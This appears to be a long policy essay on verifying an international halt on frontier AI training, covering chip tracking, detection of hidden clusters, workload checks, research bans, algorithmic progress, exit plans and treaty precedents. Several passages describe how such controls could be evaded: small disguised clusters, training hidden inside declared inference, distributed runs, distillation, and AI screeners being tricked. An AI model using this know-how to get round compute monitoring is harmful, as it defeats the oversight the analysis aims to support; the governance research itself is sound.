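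Small clusters leave another gap. Sixteen chips could do 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an existing model in about five months, or half that in the 8-bit format. A laboratory could therefore break the post-training limit on equipment it may legally keep unmonitored.

A cluster of 16 chips, the limit Scher and colleagues chose, would need about forty years to reach 10^25 FLOP when training from scratch. They argue that the limit is not too strict, because very few individuals own that many chips and because it has to allow for improvements in training methods. They would consider lowering it to 8, but chose 16 partly because even that will be challenging to enforce.

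### Finding the chips

Governments would have to track new chips, find the chips that already exist and prevent misuse of both. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how each task becomes harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the coalition would halt production at any plant they could not monitor. China's growing chip industry would make this harder,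 but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would need to find old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 10,000 old chips are missing, monitoring millions of new ones does not reduce the danger from those 10,000.

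Authorities would begin the search by requiring owners to declare their clusters and comparing the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, even 1 per cent of them would be enough for 38 hidden clusters of 260 chips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers may have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It is also easier to learn from sales records who bought a chip than where it is now. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15 per cent of the total, although Epoch was not looking for small sites.

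Satellites can find the large sites. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and removing that much heat takes cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that identifies data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites but need permission to fly over.

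Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. A utility can detect a constant 10-megawatt load, although some smelters and cryptocurrency miners draw as much. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, is typical of a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

Physical searches can find sites with about 10,000 chips or more, nearly forty times the 260 chips needed for a violation in 90 days. A hidden site just below that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. In 90 days it could reach almost 4 × 10^25, well above 10^25, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass. If a government deliberately disguised a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. However, their 10,000-chip figure rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

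Below that size, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers, such as the people who build a data centre, wire it or supply its chips. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 chips. That rating is their own judgement, and a site with 260 chips needs few staff, so there may be nobody willing to report it.

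### Checking what the declared chips do

Companies could keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. At first they would rely on continuous physical access and tamper-proof cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. These show whether anyone is moving or rewiring chips, but not what the chips are computing.

A simple technical check is for inspectors to allow only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training across many chips needs much more traffic between them than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables can serve a chatbot but cannot train a large model. A training method that tolerated slow connections would undermine this check, which is one reason the draft restricts research on decentralised training.

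Sensors outside the chip could provide further evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, which varies with the chip's work. The chip ran training, inference and unrelated jobs, with some of the training hidden inside declared inference. Hiding training this way is a realistic form of cheating, but the test used one instrumented chip rather than a data centre whose owner was trying to fool the sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, so far only a schematic design, that would tap a cluster's network cables and record the traffic so that both sides could later check it against what the operator declared.

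Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how an operator would save snapshots of a model's weights during training, with a record of the data used. A verifier would then rerun the computation between two snapshots and check whether the results matched. This can confirm that a declared run was what the operator claimed, but it cannot reveal undeclared runs.

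Controls built into the chips could go further. In one design, a second processor sits in the same tamper-proof case as the AI chip and records how many operations the chip performs and on what data. If somebody opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys and can disable itself permanently. In another design, each chip needs a licence that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence lapses. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Existing chips would also need refitting, which they hope would take one or two years.

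If inspectors could not be sure what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. This is the only method certain to work with present technology. However, *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a shutdown would end the economic benefit of continued inference and make restraint much more costly. A shutdown would also remove one of the main rewards for joining, since members are supposed to keep the use of their chips.

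If the chips keep running, a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day, a danger that arms-control specialists call breakout. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over two days, although 10^27 would take nearly eight months. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others far longer to respond. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and they are optimistic that good monitoring and determined governments could stop a breakout in time. These training times partly support that optimism for very large runs, but a government would have to notice and stop a run the size of GPT-4's within days.

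### Why research is harder to check than chips

Because algorithmic progress could make even a permitted training run dangerous, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on decentralised training, more efficient AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. The coalition would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research, or allow anyone in their territory to do it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

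Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check that others were obeying such a ban. The main difficulty is that research often leaves little physical trace. He cites a study by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, of the new methods that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight chips is half the number that anyone could keep unmonitored, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which a training run needs approval. A secret group could therefore do this kind of research without crossing either limit.

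Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large runs. A group doing banned research in secret would therefore need bigger clusters to learn which of its ideas worked at scale. Inspectors reviewing training code on declared clusters might notice an unfamiliar method, but they would not see code run on hidden ones, so the research ban also depends on the search for hidden chips.

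The researchers are easier to count. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for everyone relevant to frontier development. He lists 28 ways to check on them. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects, and both already exist. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding informants. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated methods, such as AI systems that screen an organisation's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the screening covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

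Counting people will become less useful as AI systems take over their work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence through inference alone. A year later, Chen and colleagues used agents running on a released model to design and test new training methods autonomously. The subject was alignment, but such agents could probably do some of the restricted research too. Inspectors might then have to monitor what every capable model was working on, and users could disguise their requests. Scher notes that once AI systems can do all the work, a secret project needs only chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that highly capable AI systems could not defeat.

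The ban would change how computer scientists publish. Many now share code and papers openly, sometimes while the work is still going on. Under the measures Scher and colleagues describe, organisations working near the boundary of banned research would submit their research plans before starting and their results before publication. The US has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The boundary would be harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, since the same improvement in training might serve a medical model and a general-purpose one.

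Many researchers would lose their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to offer their existing models but would have to stop research on more capable ones. People with the relevant skills might have to accept interviews, monitoring software on their work computers and checks on where they worked next. Some might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Penalties for banned research could include prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues would combine penalties with incentives, and mention the centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

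The draft is less clear about alignment research, some of which involves training or modifying capable models. The technical staff may exempt any training they consider safe, and the authors expect alignment work to continue. But the authors' examples of exemptions, such as safety evaluations and medical technology, do not include alignment research. An alignment team that wanted to exceed the training limits would have to apply for an exemption and hope that neither the United States nor China objected.

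### Who would decide

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The head of the technical body could immediately change a training limit or the boundary of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the council if its members agreed. This arrangement is quick and reflects who builds AI, but countries outside the council would have little say over rules that bind them.

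The consensus rule also weakens inspections. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. Under the draft, China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. If the council approved, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

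Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China verify compliance independently. Each would use its own intelligence agencies, receive everything the technical body learned and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. A blocked inspection would no doubt raise suspicion, but that is much less useful than entry when the site is a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, which no satellite can identify.

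### Adopting it in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the full agreement in stages, because they do not expect governments to sign it all at once. It would start with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both countries would also begin tracking chips and studying verification. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test the verification methods on each other before moving to the full agreement.

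The early steps are worth taking on almost any view of the danger, because some verification methods need years of development and knowing where the chips are would also help with milder rules. But the paper's own argument against waiting also applies to a slow start: chips will spread to more places, governments may build secret facilities, and companies may train a model that is dangerous merely to run, each of which would make the final agreement harder to enforce. The staged path makes sense only if the early stages are short or if governments slow the spread of chips in the meantime.

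### A looser design

Other proposals set much higher limits, which are easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in three of them, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre's, in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft, and require a licence above 10^25. A secret 90-day run would need about 260,000 H100s to reach the ban threshold and about 2,600 to reach the licence threshold. The larger site would be very hard to hide, but satellites might well miss the smaller one. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, Aguirre's plan includes none of the measures for finding hidden facilities.

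Aguirre would also cap a cluster's speed at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. At half that speed, which is typical, the largest legal cluster would need nearly eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP, giving other governments some time to react to a breakout. The MIRI draft would allow the technical body to impose speed limits on monitored clusters but would not require it to.

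The higher cap would let companies train models with up to a hundred times the level of compute that GPT-4 first passed. It would prevent superintelligence only if building it takes more compute than that. Nobody knows how much it takes, which is why Scher and colleagues chose their much lower cap.

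## How long a halt could hold, what it would cost and how it would end

A fixed cap on training compute weakens as training methods improve, because each permitted run yields a more capable model and inspectors have to catch smaller secret runs. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper on finding chips, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, at which forbidden runs become too small to police. How soon a halt reached that point would depend mainly on how fast algorithms improve. The main estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

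### How fast training methods improve

The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared 231 language models, mostly from the decade to 2023, by how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation that treats better methods as equivalent to more data and a larger model. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year (2^(12/8)), which people usually round to 3. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly improvement of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers pre-training, the first large run, but not post-training.

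Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This rests on only twelve Llama models, and the separate families gave results from 1-fold to 50-fold.

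On a rough estimate from the same data, a cap that froze compute but left research alone would have removed a little under half of each year's progress. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have raised them by about 0.3 with compute held fixed.

In December 2025 a MIRI researcher published a much higher estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the researcher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models used about a tenth of the compute of another released seven and a half months earlier,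 and did better on tests.

This analysis measures catch-up, or how little compute developers need to reproduce a capability that already exists. It includes gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, though the 6-fold estimate excludes models known to be distilled. The trend lines for individual scores were very noisy, with slopes from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter called the method unreliable. But the commenter's own forecast for one score implied about 13-fold, fairly close to the analysis's overall estimate of 20-fold, which had an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

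Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but questions what such figures mean. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it should have been about a million times more efficient. The two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Much of the improvement may have come from better training data. If so, a research ban that covered only algorithms would miss much of the progress it was meant to stop.

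### What progress does to a fixed cap

Suppose the largest training run before the halt used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26.) The MIRI draft's cap is 10^24, which is 500 times lower. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a run at the cap matches the old frontier after

years = ln 500 / ln *g*

The table also shows when a cheater could match it with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. In a year, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

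| Yearly improvement | What the rate represents | Run at the 10^24 cap | 16 chips running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Assumed pace under research limits | 24 years | 29 years |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 6-fold | Benchmark scores, without distilled models | 3.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | Catch-up, median | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

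At any of the measured rates, the legal cap and the search for chips would stop working within about a year of each other. Lowering the cap would not help for long, because governments would have to divide it by *g* every year to keep the capability of a permitted run constant. With 3-fold annual progress, the cap would take 4.2 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval. With 1.3-fold progress, it would take more than 17 years.

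Matching the old frontier would not be a disaster, since models of that ability already exist. But suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needs the equivalent of 1,000 times the compute of the largest run before the halt. Progress of 3-fold a year would bring that within the cap after about 12 years, and progress of 1.3-fold a year would do so after about 50. Without a halt, training compute would also keep growing. It has recently grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate companies would reach superintelligence in about two and a half years. On these numbers, a cap alone delays superintelligence by a little over nine years, and a cap with effective research limits delays it by nearly half a century.

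The 1.3-fold rate is an assumption, and nobody has tested whether a ban could achieve it. On a logarithmic scale, it is roughly a quarter of the 3-fold pace. Scher has guessed that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, even 10 per cent would give only 1.12-fold a year, and the cap would hold for 57 years. But progress may fall by less, because a small secret group could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

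The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely. Catch-up is fast partly because weaker models can learn from stronger ones. During a halt, distillation could help permitted runs approach the old frontier quickly, but there would be no stronger model to copy beyond it. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates are therefore plausible up to the old frontier and probably too high after that.

Progress may also come in jumps, so a halt could hold comfortably for fifteen years and then fail because of one discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the replacement of an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, which today's language models use.

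A more hopeful possibility for containment is that many methods bring large gains only in large runs, so a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. In experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new inventions came from running a few old ones at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version, in which capability is the quality of methods multiplied by compute, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, quality above 100 would add nothing, and capability could never exceed 100 × 100, or 10,000.

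This is too uncertain to rely on. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because those were the runs companies were paying for. Under a cap, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work in small runs, and some companies may already know a fair number of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, and that private know-how matters less for leading the field than for fitting the same abilities into smaller, cheaper models. That know-how would be unusually valuable to anyone evading a cap, although it might spread slowly because companies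 keep it secret.

### Other ways a halt could leak

A developer could avoid the limit on cluster size by dividing a run among many small sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a run spread over several clusters from one that depends on contributions from volunteers. Seventeen sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and about 400 such sites could reach 10^26 in a year. Both figures assume that slow connections between sites would not delay training. This makes evasion look easier than it is, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication.

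*The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the option of restraint, lists several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, allowing fewer chips in each, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Quick technical restrictions inside data centres, such as rechecking outputs to stop a developer from smuggling out material for secret training, could also gain time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a guess that developers would need at least a year to get around such restrictions, unless AI systems were speeding up the research. Governments could use that year to build sturdier controls.

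Public model weights are harder to deal with. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the best open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. As *The Closing Window* notes, a company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another country that no copy survived. Public models are tolerable during a halt only if none is dangerous when the halt begins. They are also well suited to distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

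Better methods would also make every hidden chip more useful. If methods improved 3-fold each year, 260 hidden chips would do as much work after five years as 63,000 chips could at the start. States that expected a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to open military data centres, so a long public negotiation could enlarge the hidden stock before the halt began.

AI systems that do AI research could invalidate most of the reasoning above. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods used to train AI, and the better systems then do more research. If the loop is strong enough, progress accelerates without any new chips. Epoch AI explains that the loop accelerates if a given increase in research effort produces enough software progress, and otherwise dies out. Current estimates fall on both sides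 of that threshold. Methods that need large training runs would slow the loop by an unknown amount.

Even a loop that died out could make a halt much shorter. If AI researchers working in secret raised progress from 1.3-fold to 6-fold a year, the cap would last three and a half years instead of 24. *The Closing Window* classes hidden chips and distributed training as difficult to reverse, and the creation of a model that can automate AI research as almost impossible to reverse. Governments that want to keep the option of a long halt therefore have to act before such a model exists, which may leave very little time.

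### Objections to delay

Even a halt that held would have drawbacks. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, is among those who worry about overhang, the stock of unused chips and methods that could produce a sudden jump when a halt ends. Suppose a halt lasts five years, the chips available for a single run double each year, and methods improve 1.3-fold a year. The first unrestricted run would then have about 119 times the effective compute of the last one before the halt. If compute had kept growing 5-fold a year and methods had kept improving 3-fold a year, as they did before the halt, that gain would have taken roughly 1.8 years.

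In this example, the world still reaches the higher level about three years later than it would have without the halt. That gain in time is the usual reply to the overhang objection, but it doesn't fully answer it, because people would have missed the chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Governments could recover much of that chance by raising the cap gradually, provided they were still in control. Overhang is mainly an argument against halts that collapse and against letting chip production continue during a halt.

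The loss of benefits is more certain. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their exemption for medical systems would help, since much of AI's value in medicine may come from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. But specialised systems have often borrowed from general research, so the exemption would probably save only part of that value.

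A halt could delay very large medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. On the most generous assumption, that safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year of delay does about as much harm to people now living as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. In the risk model used earlier, safety research reduces the risk by 5 per cent of its current level each year, so the first year of delay is worthwhile for people now living only if the initial risk is above 15 per cent. If people who would never be born after an extinction also count, delay is justified at a much lower risk.

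The objection that careless developers would overtake careful ones applies mainly to a pause by one company or country, so people who debate it often have different proposals in mind. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader complained that the essay treated a pause as a temporary measure by some countries, when its advocates meant a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation. Another reader saw no difference between the two. They differ only if the stop-gap leads to an agreement before rivals catch up, and an American pause might allow about six months for that.

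Delay might also slow the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and critics of a pause say their work from that period achieved little. A halt now would leave researchers in a much better position because they could keep studying existing frontier models, but they would learn less about failures that appear only in more capable systems. This is probably the most damaging objection for people who want a halt so that alignment can catch up, though it matters less to those who hope to use the time for something else, such as human cognitive enhancement.

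A halt would also expand surveillance and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. Officials who decide how much AI the world may have could favour their own companies or use the search for chips against political opponents. The danger would grow as the halt went on, because authorities would have to monitor smaller clusters as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. At 1.3 times a year, this would take more than ten years, but slowing progress to that rate would mean monitoring researchers instead. *The Closing Window* describes an eventual point at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model and control through compute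 is probably no longer feasible.

### Ways to end a halt

The most natural condition for ending a halt is a scientific test of alignment. Governments would resume development once researchers could show that a superintelligent system would be safe. This condition is also the hardest to write down. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that the decisive questions have no benchmark, experts would have to judge an argument instead of reading a score. A strict test could keep the halt in place indefinitely, while a loose one would give false confidence.

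Governments could leave the decision to end the halt to a vote of the governing body. The members could then take account of evidence that nobody foresaw when the rules were drafted. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could keep the halt going by refusing. It could refuse because it doubted the science, or because it was behind and wanted concessions.

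Staged resumption would raise the cap in steps, with time to study the models from each step before the next. The early steps would be fairly safe because they would only restore abilities the world has already seen. But improved methods would make each step larger than it looked. After ten years of 1.3-fold annual progress, a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would match the old frontier of 5 × 10^26. An authority that started at 10^24 and raised the cap tenfold each time would pass the old frontier on its second step, and it would still need a test of whether the third was safe.

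An expiry date would be the simplest rule and the best protection against officials who want to keep their powers. If members disagreed when the date arrived, the halt would end, whereas under a test or a consensus vote disagreement would prolong it. For someone who mainly fears misaligned AI, that is the wrong default, because alignment research might not be finished by then. Companies and states could also stockpile chips ahead of the date, which would enlarge the overhang. A short, renewable term would suit a first agreement between governments that do not yet trust each other, but it would be poorly suited to a halt meant to last decades.

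### The dispute over the exit and "Plan A"

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems, potentially for decades. Since the draft appeared in 2025, advocates of a halt and advocates of a controlled slowdown have argued on LessWrong about whether this amounts to an exit plan. Some critics said the draft had none. Its defenders answered that it creates a body that can change the rules and could approve new development once someone produced a credible safety case. They saw no point in specifying more now, because the people making the decision would know much more than anyone does today. The critics replied that a body approving development step by step would be running a controlled slowdown.

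That exchange narrowed the disagreement. Both sides expect governments to lift the restrictions eventually and would like to see credible safety cases first, but they differ over what to do in the meantime. The critics doubted that any agreement would last thirty years, because such agreements had often broken down in war games they ran. They wanted to make quick use of the time by building the most capable AI systems that people could still control and having them work on alignment. One critic accepted that the halt might need to last decades but did not accept that it would. Advocates of the halt suspected that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust.

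*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", gives the fullest account of the slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a rapid and badly controlled race to superintelligence, published it in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on *AI 2040* before its release. The new scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

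Under Plan A, the two governments make a verified deal to slow AI development, conduct it in the open and spread the benefits of AI widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. AI keeps improving throughout, and the economy might double in size every year. Plan A is therefore a form of containment rather than a halt, and it gives up far fewer of the benefits of AI than the MIRI draft would. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes other parts of the plan. The United States pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises. The world keeps AI progress reversible through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which would presumably let each side destroy the other's chips if the deal failed. Increasingly well-aligned AI systems help with alignment research, and people hand over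 control once they are certain the systems are fully aligned.

Plan A has a clearer sequence of steps than the MIRI draft, but its last step depends on the same unsolved problem of judging whether the systems are aligned. By then, much of the evidence would come from AI systems whose own alignment was in question. Researchers could study far more capable models before deciding, but the world would spend the 2030s much closer to superintelligence. If the deal collapsed halfway, companies would already have powerful systems and could quickly build superintelligence, whereas they would have further to go if a halt at the 10^24 cap collapsed.

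The loudest objection to Plan A, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to slow down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Someone who expects it decades later will see less urgency. Supporters of the plan also have doubts about whether it would work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways it could fail, including the initial treaty falling through and verification proving harder to develop than expected. Either of these two failures would also defeat the MIRI draft.

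## International treaties that restricted dangerous technologies

No government has halted AI development, so the evidence on whether a halt could hold has to come from other technologies. The conclusion usually depends on which cases are chosen. People who favour a halt tend to cite the ban on chemical weapons or the treaty that protected the ozone layer, while sceptics tend to cite the nuclear arms race.

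### How to read the cases

A list of technologies that the world gave up shows that restraint is possible, but not how often it fails. But Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that appeared and forget those that were only planned. Few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. Maas's longer list has about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study.

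Many of those cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it just as well. He accepts that some technologies were abandoned because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. He finds that worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases, which are the ones relevant to containment.

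The effect of each restriction can only be estimated, because it depends on what would have happened without the restriction. If 190 states obey a ban and only four of them ever wanted the weapon, the ban can have changed the behaviour of at most four.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test than Maas. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of that cost. Safety rules made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive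 to build. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can overcome very large incentives, especially when enforceable rules back them. He also names the main weakness of his cases, which is that the benefits were spread across society and it is unclear who could have collected them. A drug company that finished a month early might have earned little extra. An AI developer can charge for each new model, so the temptation is more direct. (The group lists ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as plausible further cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but has not investigated them.)

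Sorting treaties into successes and failures also discards useful information. A treaty that one country breaks after forty years has failed by a strict standard, yet forty years would be enough for most of what advocates of a halt want to do. The better measure is delay, the number of years between when somebody would have built the technology without the treaty and when somebody did. If a state would have had a weapon in 1975 but got one in 2006, it was delayed by 31 years. Compliance by a state that never wanted the weapon adds no delay.

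Six questions help to explain why some restrictions delayed a technology for longer than others:

1. How strongly did states or companies want the technology?
2. How many of them could build it?
3. Could others see a violation?
4. Was there a substitute?
5. Had the technology already done visible harm?
6. Who enforced the rule?

Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports research finding that, outside trade and finance, a mechanism for imposing penalties was the only feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. Treaties among fewer than about five countries also seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds of members, perhaps because small groups are already like-minded. The table applies the six questions to five cases and to a halt on AI.

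| Case | Wanted? | Who could build it | Violations visible? | Substitute? | Earlier harm? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very strongly | One state had; others could follow | Not without entry to Soviet territory | None | Two cities destroyed | A proposed UN authority |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strongly, by some states | Dozens of states | At declared sites | An ally's protection | Two cities destroyed | Inspectors report, states punish |
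| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weakly, except by a few | Any state with a drug industry | Hardly | Other weapons | Japanese attacks in China | Nobody in practice |
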